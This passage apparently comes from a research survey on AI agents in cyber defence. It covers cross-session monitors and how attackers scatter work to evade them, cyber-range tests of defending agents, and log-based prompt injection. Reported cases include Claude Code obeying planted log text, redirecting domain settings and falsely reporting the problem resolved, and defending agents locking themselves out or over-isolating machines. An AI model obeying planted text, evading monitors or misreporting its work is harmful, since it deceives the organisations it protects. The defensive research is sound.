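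4. **Escalation.** A reviewing model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster and decides whether to allow it. This happens if *s* is high, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence across sessions. For the latter, the cluster must contain *k* conversations above a minimum score, and the sum of its *k* highest scores must exceed a set limit.

For example, suppose the system reviews any single request that scores above 0.8, and any cluster whose five highest scores add up to more than 2. Five accounts each send a request that scores 0.45. None of the requests would trigger a review alone, but together they score 2.25, so the reviewing model reads all five. This may reveal that one account is mapping a system, another is checking passwords for it, and a third is preparing to copy its files.

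The clusters make this fast enough for live traffic. If *N* is the number of earlier conversations and *d* is the length of an embedding, regrouping everything for each request would take work proportional to *dN*². Comparing the request with every earlier conversation would take *dN*. The monitor compares it only with the cluster centres, at a total cost per request of

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*

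The O notation describes how the work grows. The first term is the standard monitor's work, and the second is the work of comparing the request with the *M* centres and sorting the results. *C* is the reviewing model's work, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 if not. With a million earlier conversations in 2,000 clusters, the monitor would make 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. In the experiments, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor, and the delay was mainly for the few that went to review.

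The researchers hid 50 distributed attack tasks in recorded conversations from coding agents and web assistants, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. The baseline was a standard monitor using the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same instructions. They evaluated it using both its yes-or-no decisions and a range of score thresholds.

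An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
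| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit is largest in the last two rows. To catch 85% of attacks in the busier traffic, the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations.

The stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. The researchers counted the attacker's steps before the first refusal, or all the steps in the attack if the monitor missed it. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the 99th percentile of this count (a measure of the slowest detections) was 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks, since each miss has a high step count.

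Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't measure this directly, because its rows use different false positive rates, but it does show that catching roughly 85% of attacks meant interrupting about 3% of harmless conversations in the lighter traffic and 4.3% in the heavier. More traffic brings more harmless requests that resemble parts of an attack, and these fall into the same clusters as the real attack requests.

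This is a serious limitation for a large provider, where harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in 100. In a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1.47% would mean interrupting 14,700 of them. The real rate could be higher, because the test's harmless traffic was mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, while professional security testers send requests that look far more like an attack.

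Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts with access to its scores and clusters. They found that changing file names or vocabulary could scatter an attack across several clusters, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers made the monitor consult several related clusters and keep the most suspicious evidence in each. The monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried to get a model to break its safety rules, because they used similar wording across different accounts. It still doesn't stop an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising every part of an attack.

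### Who can see which part of an attack

The coordinator in the test attack ran on a model whose conversations the monitor never saw. This is a realistic problem, because each organisation sees only part of an attack.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and results from all its accounts, and sometimes the model's reasoning | Work done with other providers' models or on the attacker's own machines |
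| Victim | Logins, commands and transfers on its own systems | The attacker's instructions, and attacks on other organisations |
| Security company with many customers | Similar events at several victims | The attacker's prompts, and organisations that are not customers |

An AI model's provider is best placed to see what an attacker intends. Anthropic was able to uncover the 2025 espionage campaign by linking sessions because the attackers had sent most of the work through its model. If attackers split the work among several providers, each has fewer sessions to link, and if they run an open-weight model privately, no provider has any.

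Private models are now a reasonable substitute for commercial ones. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM-5 solved 90% of the ten puzzles without help. An attacker with that model would have had little reason to send parts of the work to a commercial provider. Monitoring by providers is therefore most useful against attackers who need a commercial model for some of the work, and this group may shrink as open-weight models improve.

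An attacker can't escape the victim's view in the same way, because stealing files requires some action on the victim's systems. But the victim may see only a valid login and a file transfer.

### Sharing evidence and protecting privacy

Organisations can see more of an attack if they share what they know. During the July attack, for example, OpenAI could have sent Hugging Face a list of the stolen credentials on its server. Hugging Face could then have cancelled them without learning anything about OpenAI's other work.

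Providers can also help each other by sharing their flag counts. Suppose three providers each have a fleet of 45 agents like the one above, and an attacker divides 45 bad requests equally among them. Each provider sees 15 extra flags, or 2.2 standard deviations, which might happen by chance every couple of months. If they combine their counts, they see 45 extra flags on top of 135 normal ones, or 3.9 standard deviations. The providers would need to count similar things in similar ways, but they wouldn't have to reveal anyone's prompts.

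Counts can show that something is wrong, but investigators need details to find out what. They could share an attacker's network addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. These are easy to compare and usually reveal little about customers, but a swarm can change both quickly. Descriptions of behaviour, such as the order in which agents test passwords and copy files, stay useful for longer.

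Full prompts and logs are the most useful evidence, but also the most dangerous to share. A prompt may contain a company's unpublished code or a person's medical questions. A victim's logs can show when employees work, which customers use a service and which machines still have unpatched flaws. If several organisations pool this material, the shared store becomes a valuable target for attackers.

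The details that remain after names are removed may still identify someone. Replacing network addresses with fingerprints offers little protection, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type, and a computer can calculate the fingerprint of every one and look for matches. Embeddings are also risky because they preserve the meaning of the text, which is what makes them useful.

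A cryptographic method called private set intersection is a safer way to compare lists, because it lets two organisations find the entries on both lists without revealing the others. A provider and a victim could use it to check whether the same network address or stolen account appears in both their records. The method finds only exact matches, so it would not link two parts of the same attack that are worded differently.

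A provider that deletes prompts after a day protects its customers if someone breaks in, but it also loses the record of how a week-long attack began. It could keep suspicious conversations longer, but most of them would still belong to innocent people.

Sharing reports between providers can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly identifies a security tester as a criminal, others may close the tester's accounts without examining the evidence. A person should therefore check any accusation against an account holder before the provider shares it with other organisations. Providers can send warnings about stolen passwords automatically, because the owner can verify and replace a password without punishing anyone.

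## How defending agents are arranged and what they may do

When a monitoring agent classifies an alert as a real attack, it can pass the case to a person or respond itself, for example by disconnecting a machine from the network. How well a group of agents can respond depends on where its members are placed and how much authority they have.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | View | Cost | Single point of failure |
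|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a network bottleneck | Activity at one machine | One agent | The bottleneck, since nobody guards other routes |
| One independent agent on each machine | Every machine in detail, but not the links between them | Grows with the number of machines | No single agent, but perhaps a shared model |
| One agent with authority over all machines | The whole network | One agent with more to read | The agent and its credentials |
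| A team that communicates | Whatever its members see and report | Several agents and their messages | The message channel, and the lead agent if there is one |

Suppose the intruder at the machine-parts company uses the stolen maintenance password to move from the web server to the file server. An agent at the firewall between the company and the internet does not see this move, because both machines are inside the firewall. If every machine has its own agent, the one on the web server sees a strange program read a password file and the one on the file server sees an ordinary login, but neither can connect the two events.

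A central agent can connect them and cancel the password everywhere at once. But it needs administrator rights on every machine, so its credentials are the most valuable ones an intruder could steal. In a communicating team, the web server's agent could warn the others about the password, and no member would need administrator rights on every machine. An intruder could undo this advantage by blocking the messages or by taking over one member and sending false ones.

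*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a mixed design in which higher layers work out what the attacker did and plan the recovery, while agents at the lowest layer write the commands for individual components.

### Testing the arrangements against an attacking agent

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or measuring attack and defence. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) compared a bottleneck agent, independent agents and a central agent against the same attacker.

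The attacker was an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, with ordinary penetration-testing tools and one machine to attack from. It knew the address of an entry point but had no network map or passwords. The researchers gave it no tactical advice, though they sometimes had to tell it to continue when it paused.

Without defenders, the attacker had an hour on each of eight networks on a research platform called MHBench and captured 67 of 164 flags (41%). It also captured 14 of 27 flags in a commercial training lab and took over two more realistic networks, of about 20 and 15 machines, supplied by CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armies, governments and businesses.

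The researchers then placed defenders on two of the MHBench networks and tried two models in that role, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own machines. The costs below are for the defending agents in one session.

| Network | Defence | Flags captured | Cost with Opus 4.6 | Cost with alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 | – | – |
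| 6 machines | Bottleneck | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | $7.88 |
| 6 machines | One agent per machine | 0 of 6 | $11 | $51 |
| 6 machines | Central agent | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | $6.41 |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 | – | – |
| 30 machines | Bottleneck, three positions | 18–21 of 30 | $1.85–2.30 | $2.65–15 |
| 30 machines | One agent per machine | 0 of 30 | $63 | $2.15 |
| 30 machines | Central agent | 0 of 30 | $1.31 | $2.05 |

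With Opus 4.6, 30 separate agents cost about 48 times as much as one central agent. A central agent can write one set of security settings and apply it everywhere, while each separate agent has to work out much the same settings itself. The alias2-mini costs are less trustworthy, because it is hard to see how 30 agents could cost $2.15 when six cost $51.

The bottleneck agents achieved little. On the smaller network, the agent secured one of two web servers within minutes, but the attacker got in through the other, which had the same flaw. On the larger network, the paper reports that the best bottleneck agent protected 40% of the 30 flags, but the attacker had missed 10 of them even without a defender. The agent saved only two more, and only by accident, when it blocked all connections to its web server before adding any exceptions and locked out both the attacker and itself.

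The perfect results are also less impressive than they look, because on the larger network the defenders made all the servers unreachable by blocking connections by default on every machine. Their instructions were to keep services running, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags and did not report whether the services still worked. Taking the machine-parts company's website offline would prevent break-ins, but it would also stop customers from uploading drawings.

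### Passwords left valid and a team that locked itself out

The CYBER RANGES networks were a harder test, with several segments and working monitoring systems. Their defenders were teams of agents that could message each other. The teams started 30 minutes before the attacker and had the network's documentation, administrator passwords and logs.

The first network was modelled on a technology company. The Opus team changed all the passwords in the company's central directory and blocked the source of 6,192 login attempts, but it left the factory-set passwords on the monitoring systems. The attacker logged in to those systems and searched the logs, which had recorded the defenders' commands, including a new administrator password. The attacker then used that password to copy the login data for the whole directory. The attack took 12 hours and 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 11 minutes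 without defenders, and the attacker gained full control of 6 of the 13 machines instead of 11.

The alias2-mini team noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for the Opus team. It also removed a backdoor left by an earlier intruder. But it changed no passwords, so the ones the attacker found kept working. Four hours in, one of the team's 66 agents locked the whole team out of the defenders' machine by switching off password logins without first installing a key. This probably mattered little, because the attacker had copied the directory's login data more than two hours earlier. The attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as when there was no defender.

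On the second network, modelled on a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker did not gain control of anything. The Opus team removed old malware, tightened the firewalls, noticed the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini team never noticed the attacker and put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place before the team arrived, kept the attacker out.

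The study covers 20 combinations of network, defence and defending model, apparently with one run of each, which is a weak basis for comparison because these agents behave differently every time. In one undefended session on the technology company's network, the attacker took only 6 machines, the same number as against the Opus team, partly because some workstations crashed. On the second network, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over everything when there was no defence, and it controlled only three machines after the first four hours. The defended sessions lasted less than seven hours, so the shorter time may explain part of the fall from 16 machines to none.

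The paper's conclusion that defenders cut the attacker's success from 41–100% to 0–55% is too favourable. The 55% seems to come from dividing the six machines the attacker took from the Opus team by the 11 it took without defenders. The 0–55% range leaves out the bottleneck tests, in which the attacker captured 60–70% of the flags, and the alias2-mini team's defeat, in which the attacker took 85% of the machines. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a quieter one.

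The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran all the agents. Three co-authors work for CYBER RANGES. The paper declares no competing interests. It attributes alias2-mini's defeat mainly to instructions written for Opus 4.6. This is possible, but the researchers did not test alias2-mini with instructions written for it.

### Contests that penalise broken services

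An earlier study from the same company did measure whether services stayed up. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams with identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to protect its own, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services failed.

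| Outcome | Share of the 46 team results |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent got in | 28.3% |
| The defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It fixed a flaw and services stayed fully available | 23.9% |
| It fixed a flaw, services stayed available and nobody got in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when they only had to fix a flaw. When they also had to keep services available, neither side had a statistically significant advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 13.6-point advantage for defenders to a 22.3-point advantage for attackers, so the study is too small to rule out a useful advantage for either. The result also depends on what counts as success for each side, since fixing one flaw and breaking into a machine are different tasks.

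The matches show how often defenders damage what they protect. Twelve ended in draws. Of the 11 decisive matches, three were won by capturing flags and eight by keeping services running better than the opponent did. Balassone and colleagues found that defending agents frequently changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes left little time for multi-stage attacks. The company that hosted the matches has since closed the platform, so other researchers cannot repeat them.

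### Learned defenders and the CAGE challenges

Most research on autonomous response has used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated network and learns from its score which ones work. Much of this research uses CybORG, a network simulator, and the CAGE challenges, competitions built on it. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three challenges. The first two had one defender on a small company network, and the third had several defenders on a network of drones.

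In CAGE 4, five agents divide a larger network between them. They can analyse a machine, remove a malicious process, restore the machine to a clean state, set up a decoy or block traffic. The team loses points when simulated users cannot work, whether the attacker or a defender caused the interruption, so the best possible score is close to zero. The agents in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) finished fifth, the best result for an entry that did not rely on hand-written rules.

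In CAGE 4, each defender can send the others eight bits per step. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used five bits to show which parts of the network threats came from, two to show how badly the sender's part of the network was compromised, and one to show whether the sender was busy. Teams trained by reinforcement learning averaged −493 points against several kinds of attacker, while teams of language models averaged −2,547 and took about 104 times as long to run. The language models sometimes misidentified a message's sender. These results are weak evidence about current models because the teams used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, each test had only two episodes, and the instructions did not explain the scoring.

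In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025), CybORG defenders could send a single bit and had to learn what it should mean. On the largest network, these agents scored −26.4, compared with −43.4 for a method that trained on information about the whole network. Longer messages did not help. The communicating agents had no clear advantage on the simplest tests.

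Researchers have tested defending teams that communicate, but these experiments don't show how much the messages helped. Neither Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nor Castro and colleagues ran the same teams without messages, and Contractor and colleagues compared two different learning methods. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) compares language-model teams that seek agreement with teams whose members act independently, but its defenders are simulated vehicles guarding a physical perimeter.

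Some lessons from CybORG should apply to real networks. Restoring a machine interrupts its users, each defender sees only part of the network, and simple rules can be hard to beat. The scores are a poorer guide. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that the simulator deducts a point whenever a defender orders a restoration, even if the simulator discards the order because the defender is still busy. The challenge's published scoring tables do not list this penalty, which made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders. When the researchers made the attacker concentrate on disrupting services, both defenders lost about six times as many points.

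Adaptive attackers are even harder to defend against. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to plan attacks against four CAGE 4 defenders, and these attacks worsened the defenders' scores by 628% on average.

Real machines and people also behave less predictably than simulated ones. In the tests described in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), some responses failed, although the researchers had assumed that all would succeed. When a defending agent turned machines off, users turned them back on. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation whose working network uses a defender that learned its responses this way.

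### When to isolate a machine

*ARENA* (2026) distinguishes copilots, which summarise alerts and suggest what to investigate, from agents that contain a threat without waiting for approval at each step. SOAR platforms already contain known attacks automatically, but an agent may have to act on evidence that matches no known attack, so it needs a way to decide when that evidence is strong enough to justify acting.

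A simple rule is to isolate a machine when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *L* is the loss from waiting if it is, and *C* is the cost of isolating the machine needlessly. Suppose the machine-parts company's agent estimates a 5% chance that the file server is under attack. Waiting during a real attack would cost $200,000, and a needless isolation would cost $5,000 in lost work. The expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000, and the expected cost of a needless isolation is 0.95 × $5,000 = $4,750. Waiting has the higher expected cost, so the agent should isolate the server even though an attack is unlikely.

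Over 100 such alerts, the company would pay $475,000 for 95 needless isolations and avoid $1,000,000 in losses from five attacks. By the same rule, the lowest probability of an attack that justifies isolation is *C* / (*L* + *C*), about 2.4% here. If only one alert in a thousand is real, as in the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false positive rate, the agent should investigate further before isolating anything.

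The result depends heavily on how long the alternative to isolation would take. If a person could check the server within half an hour, *L* should include only the damage the attacker could do in that time. If that damage is $20,000, the expected loss from waiting falls to $1,000, and isolation makes sense only if the probability is above 20%.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies a similar rule to the attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, with a threshold of 21.9%. This is the $15 million cost of containment divided by the product of the $92.58 million expected loss and the 0.739 chance that the exploit works. This version counts the cost of isolation even when the attack is real, which is more realistic because isolation interrupts work either way. For the file server, it would raise the threshold only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

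The probability is harder to estimate than the costs. A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence is not a safe substitute for that estimate. The model isolated accounts or machines only when it was at least 95% confident, but about 1.3 of its 14 daily actions (9%) were wrong. The simulation covered only two days, so the exact figure is unreliable. A company would do better to check how often similar alerts turned out to be real attacks, and to update that record as its systems change.

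The rule also treats each machine separately. If the company has two web servers, isolating one may cost almost nothing because the other can take over, but isolating both takes the website offline. An agent could therefore shut down the business through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable, and an attacker might try to provoke it into doing so. The agent needs to recalculate *C* after every isolation, and the company should limit how many machines the agent can isolate without approval.

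### Reversible actions

Autonomous responses are safer when agents may take only actions that are easy to undo. An agent could, for example, suspend an account for an hour but not wipe a server, which may destroy data and evidence. A mistake that is easy to undo does little harm, so *C* in the isolation rule is low and the agent can act earlier and on weaker evidence.

Reversible actions, however, often only slow an intruder down. Suspending the maintenance account leaves a backdoor on the web server in place, and somebody must eventually remove it. Some actions are also less reversible than they appear. The company can reconnect its file server in seconds, but it cannot recover an order lost while the server was offline. The defenders that locked themselves out had made simple changes to settings but could no longer log in to undo them.

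To guard against lockouts, a separate program can undo each change unless the agent confirms that it can still connect. But a defence that expires on its own may do so during an attack. The Opus team's successful firewall blocks had this kind of weakness, because a restart would have erased them.

### Limited permissions

An agent that can isolate only three office computers cannot shut down the whole company, even if it makes a mistake or an intruder takes control of it. Narrow permissions also reduce what an intruder can steal. During development of the cyber-range tests, an attacking agent that shared a machine with the defender found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get around the defences. The researchers then put the two agents on separate machines, but keeping the passwords out of the instructions would also have helped.

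An agent with narrow permissions may recognise an attack but be unable to stop it. The central agents in the MHBench tests could secure 30 machines within minutes only because they had full control of them all. An agent that has to ask for more permissions during an attack loses some of the speed that justified using it.

A compromise is to give the agent broad read access but have it act through a separate program that holds the passwords. The agent might request that a machine be isolated or an account suspended, and the program would reject requests to isolate more than five machines an hour or to act on the central login server. Fixed limits also have a drawback, since an intruder who discovered them could hide on the login server. The program should therefore send rejected requests straight to a person.

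### Human approval

A person may know things that are missing from the logs, such as that an engineer is making unusual connections for an emergency repair. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares human approval with automatic containment, using a model's classifications of 73 attack cases. In the automatic policy below, the model isolated whatever it classified as malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed alerts it classified as harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

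| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| Automatic containment | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

Under the automatic policy, 2 of the 16 daily containment actions were wrong, such as when the model isolated an engineer who was handling an incident. People contained almost twice as many attacks, but this is weak evidence against fast isolation because the automatic policy also let the model close alerts, and nobody rechecked the attacks it had mistaken for harmless activity. Letting the model isolate machines but not close alerts might combine speed with better detection. The researchers did not simulate this policy, and it would still leave people about 60 alerts a day to review.

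Human approval is slowest outside working hours, when attackers are most likely to act. The simulation drew its review times from working hours, but the attack on Hugging Face took place largely over a weekend. If an attack is as fast as some of those using ARTEX, an approval request sent on Friday night could be useless by Saturday morning. People who receive dozens of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them, so that review causes delay but adds little judgement.

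The company therefore has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. At three in the morning, its agent could suspend the maintenance account, isolate the file server and page the person on call. If that person didn't respond within ten minutes, the server would stay isolated, because losing a few hours of work would do less harm than having an archive of designs stolen. The agent would leave the server's disk untouched until someone approved wiping it.

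## Deceiving defending agents through the data they read

An agent that decides whether to isolate a machine relies on logs, and attackers write part of those logs. Anyone who tries to log in at the machine-parts company can type any user name, and the login server will record it. Visitors to the website choose the addresses they request, the names of the files they upload and how their browser identifies itself. When a request fails, the error message often repeats the text that caused the failure. A language model reads all this in the same stream of text as its instructions and cannot reliably tell who wrote which words.

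A malicious request that a firewall blocks can still deceive an agent that later reads the log. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 on tests by a startup called Tenet, in which a firewall blocked a malicious web request but copied its text into the log. When an analyst asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to review the event, the agent followed instructions in that text. It pointed the organisation's domain settings at a domain the attacker controlled, then reported the problem as resolved. The attack worked in nine of ten attempts.

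Attackers may also want to hide an attack, for example by making a malicious request look like part of an approved test so that the agent closes the alert. Or they may want to misdirect the investigation. LevelBlue, a security company, describes a login name written to make a Microsoft system's log summary misidentify the machine responsible. Microsoft decided the problem did not need an immediate fix. Other attackers try to exhaust the defender with false alerts, or to provoke a harmful response, such as isolating a healthy server. *Poisoning the SOC*, a conference poster by Seymour, lists similar effects and also describes planted text that stops an agent from reaching any conclusion.

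### Hiding an attack from a small model

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well planted text hides attacks. They generated artificial log records of attacks such as password guessing and database break-ins, and added misleading text to one field of each. They used four kinds of text:

1. **Direct orders** told the model to ignore its instructions and call the record harmless.
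2. **False authority** posed as a note from a security administrator who had approved the activity.
3. **False structure** imitated the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict.
4. **Disguised orders** looked like encoded data.

The model's three tasks were to classify a record, summarise it and recommend a response. The planted text succeeded if the model classified an attack as harmless, omitted or downplayed it in the summary, or recommended doing nothing.

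Pandey and Bhujang compared four set-ups. In the first, the model received the bare records. In the second, labelled tags surrounded each field, and the instructions said that the contents were data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags, dropped the filter and limited the model's answers to a few fixed choices. Every combination of text, task and set-up used 200 records, 120 of them malicious.

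| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, false structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, false structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend, false structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
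| Average, including both kinds of orders | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct orders never worked in classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other tasks. Disguised orders never worked, but they only looked encoded, so this result is little evidence of how a model would handle text it had to decode.

Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. When false structure succeeded against an undefended model, the summary usually omitted the attack or understated its severity. It rarely described the attack as harmless, so a program that searched summaries for a false verdict would have missed nearly all of these cases.

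With fixed choices, false claims of authority succeeded in 33% of classifications, up from 15% with tags alone. The researchers suggest that a forced choice makes the model more likely to defer to the supposed administrator. The increase exceeds the 7-to-9-point margin of error, but it comes from one model and one set of instructions. The researchers also did not test the filter together with fixed choices, which might have worked better than either alone.

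The study tested only gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model could not search for more evidence, and the attacker could not try again. Results of this kind also become outdated quickly. The researchers wrote a program to imitate a model's behaviour as described in earlier studies. It predicted that direct orders would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero.

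### Newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April as agents repairing cloud systems, which read the same kinds of logs as agents that hunt intruders. Shah disguised text planted in the logs as a repair procedure. When the agents had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

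Noticing planted text did not always keep an agent safe. Sonnet 4.6 noticed it in 71.9% of trials but ran some other dangerous command in 19.4%, compared with none of 50 trials without planted text. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials and 18% of the harmless ones, so the planted text may not have been the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the suspicious-looking part of a command and ran the rest.

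Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report that text planted in logs succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three commercially deployed models. Attacks that split the text across several log records succeeded 76.4% of the time, and can get past a filter that checks one record at a time.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* used Gemini 4 to triage simulated attacks in November 2026. Instructions planted in the data did not make Gemini 4 close any additional cases. Plausible cover stories worked better. Another model wrote them into fields the attacker controlled and tried again after seeing the verdict. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 cases before the attacker added anything. The first cover story made it close 17% of the others, and three more attempts did not raise that share. The smaller Gemini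 3.1 flash-lite closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight.

The successful stories gave innocent reasons for suspicious activity, such as an approved emergency repair. The agent treats such a story as evidence rather than an instruction, so this is not strictly prompt injection. Training a model to reject orders in its data does little against these lies, since engineers do make emergency repairs and leave notes about them.

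### Provoking a damaging response

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tricked fault-repairing agents into harming the systems they maintain. Their program sends a website many faulty requests, each giving a false explanation for the resulting errors and suggesting a harmful repair, such as reverting to a software version with a known vulnerability. The errors trigger an alert that starts the repair agent, which finds the attacker's explanation when it searches the logs for a cause.

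On one test application, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 telemetry records. In a demonstration, an agent running on GPT-4o accepted the attacker's false explanation and added the server's real software version to its report. That detail made the report more convincing, so human approval may offer little protection if the reviewer reads only the report.

An attacker may not need to suggest a particular action if the agent already acts too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested incident response agents on evidence that included planted text. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 of its episodes, with a false positive rate of 82.5%, apparently the share of episodes in which it acted against something harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of episodes, with a false positive rate of 45%. Both identified the real threat whenever they acted. These rates don't show how much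 of the damage the planted text caused, because an agent that acts too readily would isolate harmless machines even without it.

A competitor who wanted the machine-parts company offline during a trade fair could fake signs of a break-in on both its web servers. The attacker would only have to raise the agent's estimated probability of an attack enough for it to take the servers offline. The agent should therefore give little weight to evidence that any visitor can create, such as the text of a web request, and more to evidence that is much harder to fake from outside, such as a sensor's record that the server has started a strange program.

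### Exhausting the defender

Suppose a team can investigate 500 alerts a day, and an attacker triggers 5,000 false ones to hide a real one. If the team picks alerts at random, it has about a 10% chance of reviewing the real one. If the company's systems also produce 500 ordinary false alerts that day, the chance falls to 9%. Without those ordinary alerts, if the intrusion triggers three separate alerts instead of one, the team has about a 27% chance of reviewing at least one of them.

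Alert floods work because many security teams are already overloaded. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security team receives more than 17,000 alerts a week, over 51% of them false. *CORTEX* cites the break-in at the American retailer Target, where security products had raised alerts but the team was overwhelmed by noise.

Ranking or grouping the alerts can change the odds completely, for better or worse. The table ignores the ordinary false alerts.

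| How the team chooses 500 alerts | Chance of reviewing the real one |
|---|---|
| At random | 10% |
| By rank, if the real alert ranks above 95% of the false ones | 100% |
| By rank, if it ranks above only 80% | 0% |
| 400 by rank and 100 at random, if it ranks above only 80% | 2% |
| Equally from 41 groups, if the real alert has its own group | 100% |
| Equally from 40 groups, if it shares one with 125 false alerts | 10% |

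The team reaches the real alert in the second row, where about 250 false alerts rank above it, but not in the third, where about 1,000 do. Strict ranking can therefore be worse than reviewing alerts at random if attackers know how to make the false alerts look more serious than the real one. Setting aside some reviews for randomly chosen alerts gives the team a small chance of finding a low-ranked attack. Grouping alerts helps when the false ones share a source or a pattern, but attackers can defeat it by making the false alerts resemble the real attack.

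*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* ranks alerts partly by rarity. If a detection rule gives an event a score of *s* and fires *f* times a day, the event's weight is

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

In the simulation, this cut false alerts from 290 to 30 a day without missing more attacks. But an attacker can make a rare alert common. An event with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.008 if an attacker triggers the rule 1,000 times a day. A real alert from that rule then loses weight along with the false ones. Harmless programs had a similar effect in the simulation. When 300 new ones appeared each day, the system caught only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%.

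Defenders can resist this by calculating rarity separately for each machine, using the previous month's data so that one day's flood barely changes it. They should also treat the sudden appearance of 5,000 alerts as a warning in itself. However, *Cutting the Fuse* notes that ranking by frequency often fails to pick out a quieter intruder's use of legitimate system commands.

A model can also investigate every alert before the team sees it. In the simulation, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of false alerts, but it also removed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks. At the same error rates, it would reduce the 5,000 false alerts to 500, and the real attack would have about a 69% chance of reaching the team instead of 10%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because an attacker would design the false alerts to be hard to dismiss.

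### What each defence stops and loses

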